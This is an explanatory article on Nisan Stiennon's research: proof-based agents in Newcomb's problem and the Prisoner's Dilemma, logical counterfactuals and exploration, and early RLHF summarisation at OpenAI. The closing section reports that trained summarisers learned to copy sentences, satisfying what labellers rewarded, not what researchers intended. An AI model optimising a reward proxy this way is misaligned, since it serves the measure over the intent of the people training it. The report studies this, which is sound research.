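# Nisan Stiennon's writing on decision theory, game theory and alignment

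## Career and the 2012 post on agents made from arithmetic

Nisan Stiennon is a mathematician who works on decision theory, game theory and AI alignment, the field of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He posts as Nisan on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, and on the related AI Alignment Forum. Many of his posts are about agents that reason about programs, including their own. As a researcher at OpenAI, he used human feedback to train language models to summarise text.

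The Future of Life Institute's short profile, *Nisan Stiennon*, outlines his career. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at Stanford in 2013, in algebraic topology, and was a software engineer at Google from 2014 to 2018, where he worked on YouTube's recommendation system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the theory of AI agents, lists him in its *Research Workshops* as attending in September and December 2013, May 2014 and November 2016. He joined OpenAI's Alignment team in 2018. In 2021 he turned to game theory and theoretical computer science, with funding from the Center on Long-Term Risk, and then moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, where Andrew Critch advised him.

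### Newcomb's problem and the actions an agent will not take

Stiennon wrote the earliest post discussed here in February 2012, before the doctorate, as part of an effort to formalise decisions like the one in Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a very reliable predictor puts 1,000 dollars in one box and either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing in a second. The player takes either both boxes or only the second, which the predictor has filled only if it expected the player to take that box alone. The contents are already fixed when the player chooses, which is a reason to take both. Yet players who take only the second box leave with the million, while those who take both leave with 1,000 dollars.

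Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, recommends taking one box. An agent following UDT treats its choice as the output of a computation and asks which output would have the best results everywhere that computation runs, including in the predictor's model of the player. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent picks a whole policy in advance and does not reconsider it in light of later observations. In UDT, the world is a program with no inputs, so its result is already fixed. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, explained in what sense an agent can control such a program even though it has no explicit variable for the agent's choice.

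An agent in this position has the source code of the world and of itself, but doesn't know the result of running them. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet worked out. To choose well, the agent also needs logical counterfactuals, which are statements of what would follow if a computation, such as its own decision procedure, gave an output it does not in fact give.

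These are hard to define precisely. In ordinary logic, an "if–then" statement with a false first half is true whatever the second half is. So if the agent will take both boxes, "if it takes one box, it gets nothing" and "if it takes one box, it gets a billion" are both true. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, observed that in a deterministic universe it is also true that a different choice would have made Santa appear, and that in a computable universe such statements are provable. An agent that chooses by searching for proofs can therefore choose badly without making a logical error. It can find a proof that it will take both boxes, deduce that one box would pay nothing, and therefore take both, which makes the first proof correct. Benson-Tilsen (2014) calls this the problem of spurious counterfactuals. Slepnev called such statements "silly" and admitted that he could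 not say exactly what separates them from serious ones.

Later theories have the same gap. Functional decision theory, a relative of UDT by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, requires an agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood about its own output. The critique *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute what would follow. It asks why the agent should not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary contingent claim.

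Slepnev got around the difficulty by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program ever stops, and therefore whether a given statement has a proof. He credited this solution to Vladimir Nesov and himself. The agent begins by "playing chicken with the universe", which means that if its formal system proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. Otherwise, it looks for a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff.

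In Newcomb's problem, the system can prove from the world's code alone that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000. Suppose it also proved that taking one box yields 42. Together, the two results for one box would imply that the agent does not take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore proves only one payoff for each action, and the agent takes one box. Nesov wrote in the comments that he had found the chicken rule in explicit form that April.

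### The agent as a formula

In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Nisan (2012) worked through Slepnev's construction with the proofs written out, replacing the program and its oracle with formulas of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. He credited the ideas to Slepnev and Nesov and warned that he might have introduced errors.

The set-up has two parts. A world function $U$ returns a pair of payoffs, one for each of two players. An agent function $A$ takes the code number of the world and an index, 0 or 1, for which player it is, and returns $C$ (cooperate) or $D$ (defect). The agent applies the following rules in order:

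1. If PA proves that the agent's output is $C$, the output is $D$.
2. If PA proves that the output is $D$, the output is $C$.
3. If for some numbers $a > b$ PA proves "output $C$ means payoff $a$, and output $D$ means payoff $b$", the output is $C$.
4. Otherwise the output is $D$.

The diagonal lemma, a standard tool of logic, lets the rules for $A$ mention $A$ without circularity. Every formula has a code number, called its Gödel number, so one can define a function $\varphi$ that takes the Gödel number of any candidate agent and applies the four rules to that candidate. The agent is a formula $\psi$, supplied by the lemma, for which PA proves that $\psi$ gives the same output as $\varphi$ applied to $\psi$'s own Gödel number.

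Rules 1 and 2 are the chicken rule, and the first lemma in the post shows that neither ever applies. The proof needs a different assumption for each rule. For rule 1, it is enough that PA is consistent. If PA proved that the output is $C$, it would also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that rule 1 applies and the output is $D$, so PA would be inconsistent.

Now suppose PA proves that the output is $D$. PA also proves that the condition of rule 2 holds, so the output would have to be $C$ unless rule 1 came first. PA must therefore prove that rule 1 came first, which by the previous argument amounts to proving that PA is inconsistent. Such a proof would contradict the consistency of a stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, or PA + Con(PA). It would not contradict the consistency of PA itself, because a consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency. All the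 results in the post therefore assume that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. This assumption is mild, since anyone who believes that the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers should accept it.

Nisan first tested the agent in a world that yields one amount for cooperating and another for defecting. Under the consistency assumption, the agent cooperates exactly when cooperating yields more.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

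The harder test is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the same agent fills both seats. The payoffs to either player are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

$A_0$ and $A_1$ denote the outputs of the two copies. Both come from the same formula, but each copy looks for proofs about its own payoff, so showing that they act alike requires an argument. Nisan eventually settled on the following one.

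Assume for the moment that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, and suppose $A_0 = C$. Rules 1 and 2 did not apply and rule 4 gives $D$, so rule 3 must have applied, which means PA proves some payoff $a$ for cooperating and some smaller payoff $b$ for defecting. If $a$ were anything but 1 or −1, PA would prove that the agent does not cooperate, which the lemma excludes. Similarly, $b$ must be 0 or 2. The only pair with $a > b$ is 1 and 0, and those are the payoffs when the other player makes the same move, so PA has proved $A_0 = A_1$. Because the game is symmetric, rule 3 also applies to the second copy by the same proof, and $A_1 = C$. Exchanging the copies gives the converse, so either both cooperate or both defect.

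An argument within PA cannot use the consistency assumption, but it can proceed by cases. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so rule 1 applies to both copies and both defect. If PA is consistent but PA + Con(PA) is not, PA proves that both defect, so rule 2 applies and both cooperate. In the remaining case, the copies match by the argument in the previous paragraph. Since the copies match in every case, PA proves $A_0 = A_1$. PA therefore proves that cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0, as rule 3 requires. Given the consistency assumption, rules 1 and 2 do not apply, so both copies cooperate.

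### Corrections in the comments

The proof in the body of the post instead used Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then PA proves $P$. The theorem applies here because a proof that the copies match would lead each copy to cooperate, so they would match. Slepnev commented that the theorem should not be necessary, and guessed that Nisan had defined the agent asymmetrically, as in Slepnev's earlier *AI cooperation in practice*. Nisan agreed that the oracle version was more symmetric, since its agent has a third option, to "break down and cry" when it finds no proof. He later posted the Löb-free proof given above without changing the agent's definition.

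The asymmetry did cause trouble in another version of the game. The agent needs a proof to output $C$ but outputs $D$ by default, so Nisan wanted to check what happens when the two labels are exchanged. In that version, $C$ has a payoff of 0 or 2, $D$ has a payoff of −1 or 1, and the good joint outcome is for both copies to output $D$. At first he could only conjecture that they would. Proving it requires showing that no proof favours $C$, because the agent has no rule for acting on a proof that $D$ is better.

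The result that became Proposition 4 shows that both copies output $D$. PA again proves that the copies match, so it proves that $C$ yields 0 and $D$ yields 1. If PA also proved that $C$ yields some other amount, it would prove that the agent does not output $C$, which the lemma on chicken rules out. This proof shows the purpose of the chicken rule more clearly than anything else in the post, because the agent's choice depends on the absence of a spurious proof. The missing step had been to show that PA can prove true inequalities between the numbers in question. Nisan derived this from the converse Barcan formula, a known principle of provability logic that he stated without proof.

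One commenter said the work was wrong because rule 3 quantifies over numbers inside a claim about provability. Nesov called this a minor technical inaccuracy, and Nisan provided the substitution function that fixes it. In another exchange, Nisan withdrew the post's claim that the function behind the agent is recursive, meaning that a program could compute it, because the function has to determine whether various statements are theorems of PA, which no program can do in general. He added that if the agent were computable, PA would prove what it does.

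That correction matters because the approach requires an uncomputable agent. Rules 1 and 2 work only if PA cannot settle the agent's output, and PA can settle the output of any program that halts. The oracle serves the same purpose in Slepnev's version, as he acknowledged. Nobody could build the 2012 agent, and Nisan's closing open questions include how to make computable agents, how to let them reason under uncertainty, and how this one would fare when the two players' payoffs differ. A commenter on Slepnev's post had already judged such games very difficult, with "no foothold at all".

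### Cooperation by proof after 2012

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) next studied how different agents can cooperate by reading each other's source code, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Earlier authors had proposed an agent that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two versions written in different programming languages would defect against each other. The paper's FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. It has no chicken rule and does not compare payoffs.

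Suppose two FairBots are written differently, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the statements that the first and the second cooperate. With $\Box$ for "PA proves", the definitions give $\Box P \to Q$ and $\Box Q \to P$. Together these imply $\Box(P \wedge Q) \to (P \wedge Q)$, and Löb's theorem then gives $P \wedge Q$, so both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result for FairBot against itself to an unpublished draft by Slepnev.

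FairBot also cooperates with an agent that cooperates unconditionally, even though it would gain more by defecting. PrudentBot, from the same paper, corrects this by also requiring a proof that its opponent defects against an agent that always defects. It looks for that second proof in PA + Con(PA) because proving that FairBot defects requires proving that a certain proof does not exist, and, as in the 2012 post, PA cannot do this without assuming its own consistency.

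The paper came out of an April 2013 MIRI workshop whose list of participants does not include Stiennon. He and Slepnev attended the September 2013 workshop, where participants built on the paper's results. Critch (2016) later solved the problem of computability by proving a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited computing resources, which lets real programs cooperate in this way.

Löb's theorem itself came back into question in 2023. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, proved cooperation in a group of agents from a lemma of James Payor, with proofs that Critch reckoned about three times more efficient. Payor's lemma states that if $x \leftrightarrow \Box(\Box x \to x)$ is provable, then so is $x$. The proof in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* is short:

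1. $x \to (\Box x \to x)$ is a tautology.
2. Hence $\Box x \to \Box(\Box x \to x)$.
3. By the hypothesis, $\Box(\Box x \to x) \to x$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give $\Box x \to x$.
5. Step 4 is provable, so $\Box(\Box x \to x)$.
6. Steps 3 and 5 give $x$.

As a rule for an agent, the condition is roughly "I cooperate if it is provable that, given a proof of my cooperation, you cooperate". *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post online by March 2026, uses Kripke frames to measure the gain in simplicity. The frames are diagrams of possible worlds in which "provable" means "true in every world visible from here". Ruling out defection between two agents of Payor's type requires looking two worlds deep, which the post likens to imagining the other player imagining oneself. For FairBot with Löb's theorem, the depth is four.

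Payor's rule turned out to describe the same agent as FairBot's. Let $F$ stand for "I cooperate" and $O$ for "my opponent cooperates". FairBot's rule is then $F \leftrightarrow \Box O$, and Payor's is $F \leftrightarrow \Box(\Box F \to O)$. If $O$ is provable, so is $\Box F \to O$, and Payor's rule gives $F$. Conversely, under Payor's rule $F$ is equivalent to a statement that something is provable, and PA can verify its own proofs, so $F$ implies $\Box F$ and then $\Box\Box F$. Combined with $\Box(\Box F \to O)$, that yields $\Box O$. Payor's approach therefore offers an easier proof of cooperation but not a new kind of agent. *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) notes the equivalence and asks whether every such construction leads back to the same agent. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor had presented five further ways to avoid Löb's theorem, but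 later added a note that they might be closer to simply using the theorem than they had first seemed.

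## Posts on logical counterfactuals, 2015–2018

The agent in the 2012 post acts only on proofs, so it cannot use a well-founded guess. Stiennon's decision theory posts from 2015 to 2018 use probabilities instead. They rely on reflective oracles and logical inductors, which address different parts of the difficulty of reasoning about oneself.

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that may themselves consult the oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano 2015) introduced it to describe games in which an agent treats the other players as ordinary parts of its environment. Ordinary programs cannot all predict each other perfectly, because one of them could do the opposite of whatever another predicts. *Forum Digest* (jessicata 2015) describes a version in which a program queries the oracle on whether machine $M$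 returns 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher than $p$ and no if it is lower, but may answer at random if it is exactly $p$. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. No fixed answer is correct, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle may answer at random.

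In February 2015 Nisan posted *Oracle machines for automated philosophy*, which was, according to jessicata, a write-up of an idea of Paul Christiano's. The post used reflective oracles to define a thought experiment in which a person can ask themselves questions and get the answers immediately, and can ask more such questions while working out each answer.

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and improves them over time. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) model this as a market where traders buy and sell shares in sentences. A share pays 1 dollar if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the probability $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ is the price of sentence $\phi$ on day $n$. Roughly, an algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader using a fast (polynomial-time) strategy and risking a limited amount can make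 unlimited profits. For example, if the late digits of $\pi$ are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7. Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor is computable, but it is very inefficient, most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it does not make decisions.

### Why exploration fails

An obvious way to turn a logical inductor into an agent is to have it take the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking that action. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a problem with this approach, which is a version of the spurious counterfactual problem in proof-based agents. Suppose an agent can take 5 dollars or 10 dollars. A trader who holds most of the money in the market bets that taking the 10 would have a terrible result, with the bet void if the agent doesn't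 take it. The agent believes the market price and takes the 5. The bet is then void, so the trader loses nothing, and the same thing can happen the next day.

Exploration means taking a random action with small probability, so that every action has nonzero probability and the agent can condition on it. It serves the same purpose as the chicken rule did in 2012. Exploration sometimes tests the trader's bets, and the agent learns to take the 10 almost always. One drawback is that an agent making many decisions will occasionally do something disastrous. A deeper problem is that an exploratory action can be more or less predictable than a deliberate one.

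The Agent Simulates Predictor problem, a version of Newcomb's problem, shows the effect. The predictor has less computing power than the agent, so the agent can work out the prediction before it acts. In *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, from February 2018, Nisan used the inductor's own beliefs on the previous day as the predictor:

$$U_n = 10^6\,\mathbb{P}_{n-1}(A_n=1) + 10^3\,\mathbf{1}(A_n=2)$$

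Here $A_n=1$ means taking one box and $A_n=2$ means taking both. The last term adds 1,000 dollars when the agent takes both.

Suppose the agent normally takes one box but occasionally explores by taking both. The predictor cannot tell when this will happen, so it still gives one-boxing a probability close to 1 on those days, and the agent receives about 1,001,000 instead of the usual 1,000,000. The agent concludes that taking both boxes is better and starts to do so regularly. The predictor then lowers the probability it gives to one-boxing, and the agent stops receiving the million. Garrabrant found the same pattern in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. The opponent cannot predict random defections, so the agent does better when it defects and learns to defect.

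### Early ignorance and late knowledge

Nisan's first remedy in the February post was to make the agent's exploration predictable. The agent decides whether to explore using a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor, at a much earlier stage $k$, gives it a probability below $\varepsilon$. The inductor cannot predict such a sentence at stage $k$, but at later stages it can compute whether the sentence was true. The predictor therefore knows when the agent will explore, so two-boxing by exploration yields only 1,000. To value an action it is almost sure not to take, the agent uses its stage-$k$ beliefs about what happens when it explores. Under reasonable assumptions, it then takes one box.

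The drawback is that the agent values those actions using out-of-date knowledge. To show how this goes wrong, Nisan added a bonus of 1,000,000 for taking both boxes when a certain sentence $X$ is true. The predictor gives $X$ a probability of one half, but the agent knows whether it is true by the time it acts. The agent should take both boxes if $X$ is true and one box otherwise. If it does, the predictor gives one-boxing a probability of one half, so one-boxing is worth 500,000 when $X$ is false. But the valuation at stage $k$ doesn't take into account that $X$ is false. It includes half the bonus, which puts two-boxing at 501,000, so the agent takes both boxes when it should take one.

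The proposed solution combines stage $k$'s ignorance of the action with stage $n$'s knowledge of everything else:

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi\mid\psi) := \sum_y \mathbb{P}_k(\phi\mid\psi\wedge Y=y)\,\mathbb{P}_n(Y=y)$$

$Y$ is a variable that carries the useful late information but is independent of $\psi$, the statement about the action, under the probabilities assigned at stage $k$. In the example, $Y$ can be $X$. When $X$ is false, the agent now values one-boxing at 500,000 and two-boxing at 1,000, so it correctly one-boxes. When $X$ is true, it values one-boxing at 1,000,000 and two-boxing at 1,501,000, so it correctly two-boxes.

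When the late information is correlated with the action, the agent needs a version without the correlation. Nisan compared this to differential privacy, which studies how to release statistics without exposing the individuals behind them. In this case, the agent's action must be kept private. The post constructs $Y$ and gives a theorem that such an agent does at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action, up to an error that vanishes over time.

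The theorem does not work as stated. Nisan added a warning of "major flaws" at the top and explained in a comment that $Y$ must share as much information as possible with $X$ without conditioning on the action, whereas the post had maximised the information they share once the action is known. He also said that the choice of $X$ was "doing a lot of work". A fair coin shows why the first correction matters. Let $X$ be the coin toss and let the agent have two actions, with the toss and the action each coded as 0 or 1. Their XOR is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The coin and the XOR are each independent of the action, and either one reveals the coin once the action is known, so both satisfy the post's criterion equally well. But an agent that holds the XOR fixed while it imagines changing its action will also imagine that the coin changes.

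Earlier work on logical inductors had a similar problem. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen described a scheme in which traders predict what would follow from each possible action, but the market can score them only on the action the agent takes. Benson-Tilsen expected the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals and offered it as a baseline, thanking Stiennon for working through the details of a previous draft.

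### A test for counterfactuals

In July 2018 Nisan set logical inductors aside and posted *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, which defines a family of simpler problems that pose the same difficulty. The agent receives an observation and a prior, a probability distribution over everything in the problem. It returns a predicted distribution of utility for each action. The environment then carries out the action with the highest expected utility or, with probability $\varepsilon$, a random one. The prior has to be accurate about the agent's behaviour, which depends on the prior. A fixed-point argument is meant to guarantee that such a prior exists.

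The prior corresponds to an early stage of a logical inductor, and updating on the observation corresponds to the later stages. In the interesting cases, the observation reveals whether the agent is about to explore. An agent that ignores the observation can evaluate each action by conditioning on it, since the agent thinks it might take any of them. It does fairly well but wastes information. An agent that updates on the observation knows whether it will explore, so it assigns some actions probability zero and cannot condition on them.

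Nisan scored agents on the utility they obtain and on the accuracy of their prediction for the action they take. The second score makes it possible to test counterfactuals without first settling which ones are true, but it does not directly test predictions about actions not taken.

One commenter called exploration a hack and argued that good decisions should not depend on a trembling hand. An agent that has not finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, and the commenter thought a better theory would use that uncertainty. Another reader pointed out that nearly all algorithms for repeated gambles explore. The reply was that exploring in early rounds yields information for later ones, which doesn't justify exploring in a one-off decision. In *All of Nisan's Comments + Replies*, Nisan agreed that exploration is a hack but considered it a separate question, since the agent still has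 to decide what to hold fixed when it imagines acting differently, whatever keeps the probabilities of actions above zero.

### Thin and thick counterfactuals

*Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, from the end of July, is about that choice. Suppose you guess that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. How would it have landed if you had guessed tails? If you hold the coin fixed, the answer is tails. But you could also hold fixed the XOR of the guess and the coin. They differed, so they must still differ, and the coin would have landed heads.

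The second answer is silly because guesses don't affect coins. A causal model of the world includes that fact, but a joint probability distribution doesn't. If the coin is fair, the coin and the XOR are each independent of the guess, so the distribution gives no reason to prefer one over the other. A logical inductor supplies only a joint distribution, so it doesn't settle the choice either.

Nisan called any formally admissible choice of what to hold fixed a thin counterfactual, and gave three definitions of increasing generality. In the simplest, $A$ and $C$ are independent variables, each with a finite or countable set of values, and every value of $C$ is equally likely. A thin counterfactual assigns to each value $a$ a permutation $\phi(a)$ of the values of $C$. If one observes $A=a$ and $C=c$, then under $A=a'$ one would have observed

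$$C=\phi(a')\big(\phi(a)^{-1}(c)\big)$$

The coin stays fixed if both permutations leave it alone. The XOR stays fixed if $\phi(\text{tails})$ leaves the coin alone and $\phi(\text{heads})$ swaps its two sides. If the guess is heads and the coin shows tails, undoing the swap gives heads and $\phi(\text{tails})$ leaves that unchanged, so the formula gives heads, as before.

The second definition drops the requirement that all values be equally likely. Given any joint distribution over $A$ and $Y$, it requires a variable $Z$, independent of $A$, such that $A$ and $Z$ together carry the same information as $A$ and $Y$. In the third definition, $Z$ can be randomness that the observed values don't fully reveal, and $Z$ only has to reproduce the right distribution of $Y$ for each value of $A$.

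A thick counterfactual is a concept that determines which thin counterfactual is the right one. Judea Pearl's causal models provide one for ordinary events, but Nisan wrote that nobody had formalised one for logical uncertainty. A commenter suggested holding fixed whichever variable is simpler, then noticed that this ranking is arbitrary, because one can take the XOR as basic and define the coin from it. Another commenter, quoted in *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, objected that saying "heads" aloud might physically disturb the toss. Nisan accepted that the guess should come after the coin has landed.

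### An agent that chooses its own counterfactual

In September 2018 Nisan posted *Counterfactuals and reflective oracles* to replace the flawed February post. It describes an optimal agent for a version of the July environment. This version has a hidden state $S$, with all values equally likely, and a variable $E$ that is either an action the agent must take as exploration or the symbol $*$, which means the agent chooses freely. The observation $O$ encodes $E$ and $S$ together, but the agent doesn't know the code. The utility depends only on the action and the hidden state. A reflective oracle lets the prior describe an agent that consults that same prior.

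Each possible code $\kappa$ is a thin counterfactual, because it determines which hidden state the agent holds fixed when it considers other actions. Given a code, the agent values an action $a$ as follows:

1. It decodes its observation to find the hidden state $s$.
2. It forgets the observation, and with it the knowledge of whether it is exploring, but remembers $s$.
3. It conditions on taking $a$. This is possible because exploration is independent of the hidden state, so $a$ still has some chance of occurring.

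The result is a weighted average of what happens in state $s$ when exploration forces $a$ and when the agent chooses $a$ freely:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[U\mid O=\kappa(a,s)]\,P(E=a)+\mathbb{E}[U\mid O=\kappa(*,s),A=a]\,P(A=a\mid O=\kappa(*,s))\,P(E=*)}{P(E=a)+P(A=a\mid O=\kappa(*,s))\,P(E=*)}$$

Before using its observation, the agent calculates from the prior alone how much utility it would expect with each code, then adopts the code with the highest expected utility. The word "would" seems to require another counterfactual. Nisan answered that the agent is a program, and that a program comes with its own thick notion of what it would do on a different input.

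The requirement that the prior match the agent's behaviour prevents wishful thinking when the agent chooses the most profitable counterfactual. Without it, a wrong code could match an observation made in the rain with explorations that took place in dry weather, making it look attractive to leave the umbrella at home. With the requirement, if the agent regularly left its umbrella at home in the rain, the prior would contain the results of doing so, and they would outweigh the few misplaced explorations.

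The first theorem bounds the error in the agent's estimate of the expected utility of the action it takes. If utilities are bounded by $U_{\max}$ and the agent is not exploring, this error is at most $4U_{\max}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with probability at least $1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the error is at most $0.04\,U_{\max}$ with probability at least 0.99.

The second theorem states that the agent obtains the highest expected utility possible, given that it must sometimes explore:

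$$\mathbb{E}[U]=\frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}\sum_a\mathbb{E}[U\mid A=a]+(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}[U\mid A=a,S]\Big]$$

The argument is that the true code is among the candidates and would achieve this maximum, so the code the agent picks must do at least as well. One step treats the agent's estimate for its chosen action as exactly equal to the utility it receives, although the estimate also includes some exploration data. With that data accounted for, the agent comes within $2\varepsilon U_{\max}$ of the maximum, which is slightly weaker but enough for the purpose.

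### Troll Bridge and counterfactual mugging

Nisan listed two problems that this agent gets wrong. In Troll Bridge, the agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put, but if it crosses as an experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The September framework cannot express this, because its payoffs don't depend on why the agent acted. In an extended framework, the agent would avoid crossing. Nisan suspected that exploring at every step of a logical inductor would help, but had not worked this out. Nisan's reason was that a troll that punishes exploration at one step doesn't punish it at the previous step.

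Not everyone agrees that an agent should have to pass this test. *Musings on Exploration*, also from 2018, argues that randomised experiments are so important for learning about causes that nobody should expect an agent to behave optimally when a troll targets those experiments. A person might also learn never to cross a bridge if it exploded whenever they felt like trying something unusual.

In a purely logical version, which is harder to dismiss, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while its system of logic is inconsistent. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing leads to −10. If its logic were consistent, it would stay put, so crossing would show that the logic was inconsistent, and the bridge would explode. The agent can therefore prove that if crossing provably leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing leads to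 −10, so it stays put, although it could have crossed safely.

The other problem the agent fails is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, an agent's best policy is to pay on tails. After seeing tails, it gains nothing by paying, and Nisan's agent refuses, which the post marks as "bad". An updateless agent pays, because it chose its policy before the toss.

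This is the second of Garrabrant's two obstacles. When the unknown fact is a coin toss, an agent can go back to its prior and choose a policy there. Nobody knows how to do this for the result of a computation, because a logical inductor's beliefs don't start from a prior that the agent could return to. Garrabrant did not think the problem was contrived. For example, someone with no secret may still refuse to answer questions, so that refusing gives nothing away when they do have one.

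### Later positions

Abram Demski, who took part in the discussions behind these posts, later came to think that the problem of counterfactuals was mostly settled except for the mathematics. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argued that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its ordinary conditional ones, because otherwise someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. Yet an agent that computes its counterfactuals from conditional probabilities fails the logical Troll Bridge. Demski proposed that the agent learn the two separately, so that they agree in real situations but may differ in hypothetical ones. A hypothetical proof that crossing is bad would then not have to lower the agent's counterfactual estimate, so the argument from Löb's theorem would fail and the agent would cross.

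Demski's approach also drops forced exploration, because an agent that explores at random will eventually press any button that destroys the world. Instead, the agent should experiment only when the information seems worth the risk. But Demski had not constructed such a theory, and wrote that none of the proposals would handle counterfactual mugging.

In an exchange with Nisan, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, rejected the usual instruction to suppose that the predictor is always right, because nobody has defined what that supposition means. Kosoy's agent instead assumes that it will be richly rewarded if the predictor errs, and picks the policy whose worst outcome is best. Outcomes in which the predictor errs are never the worst, so they don't affect its choice. When Nisan asked about Agent Simulates Predictor, Kosoy replied that a related theory of learning with limited computing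 resources covers it, because agents in that theory can learn whether it is better to predict or to be predictable.

People still refer to the original obstacles. Comments linking to Garrabrant's post appeared in June and September 2025 and in January 2026, nearly eight years after Nisan first tried to get around the problem of exploration.

### Beliefs at different timescales

The last post of this period, *Beliefs at different timescales* (November 2018), is about logical uncertainty but involves no decision. In it, Nisan asks why a game of chess is the opposite of an ideal gas. For a gas, we have a good short-term model, in which particles bounce off each other. Simulating the collisions for long enough would predict the gas most accurately, but it takes too much computation, so we use the cruder Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. For chess, we can model single moves with a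 neural network and play the game out to the end. But if both players are better than we are, their Elo ratings, which are based on past results, predict the winner more accurately.

Let $P_1$ be a model of the next move and $P_n$ a model of the next $n$ moves. One can build a long-term model from $P_1$ by multiplying the probabilities of successive moves, and a short-term model from $P_n$ by adding the probabilities of all continuations that begin with a given move. For a reasoner with unlimited computing power, the two models would agree. In chess the multiplication is easy, but the sum has exponentially many terms, so we can have a good long-term model and still lack the computing power to use it to correct a worse short-term one. Nisan took it as a sign of a player's intelligence that we can predict what the player will achieve better than what the player will do.

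Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, suggested writing out the nested sums in the notation, and the post now includes them. Other readers questioned the analogy. A physicist noted that computing the Boltzmann distribution takes a great deal of computation even for simple systems. One commenter argued that the two cases differ because we have a nearly exact short-term model of a gas but not of a chess player. With the source code of both players, we could simulate the game and predict the result better than the ratings do. On that view, calling something intelligent is partly an admission that we lack a detailed model of it. A commenter wrote that this conclusion is less ridiculous than it first sounds.

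Nisan conceded the analogy was imperfect, because Elo ratings predict only who wins, while a simulated gas gives the position of every particle. A better comparison would use a model that evaluates a whole game by whether each move is plausible and whether the stronger player won. But Nisan did not think exactness was essential, and expected even a noisy simulation of the collisions to predict the particles better than the Boltzmann distribution.

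## Summarisation research at OpenAI and comments on alignment

At OpenAI, Stiennon did experimental work on training language models to write summaries. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary, but people can usually tell which of two summaries is better. The team's method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which output they prefer, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

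At the time, researchers mostly trained summarisers to imitate human-written summaries and graded them with ROUGE, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. Training by imitation penalises an invented fact no more than an unusual synonym, and ROUGE scores correlate poorly with readers' opinions of the summaries.

### The first attempt

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The paper lists Ziegler and Stiennon as equal contributors. In the easier experiments, people read a passage from a book and chose the best of four continuations. About 5,000 such choices were enough to teach the model to write cheerful or vividly descriptive prose, which people preferred to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

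Summarisation was harder, and the model mostly learned to copy. After training on 60,000 choices, it lifted whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, but liked them slightly less than those from a program that returned the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because they skipped greetings and other preamble.

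Copying does keep summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 and 29 of them accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by imitation. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and they suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of the four-way choices and with the labellers on only about 40%. So the 96% mainly shows that the model learned what the labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

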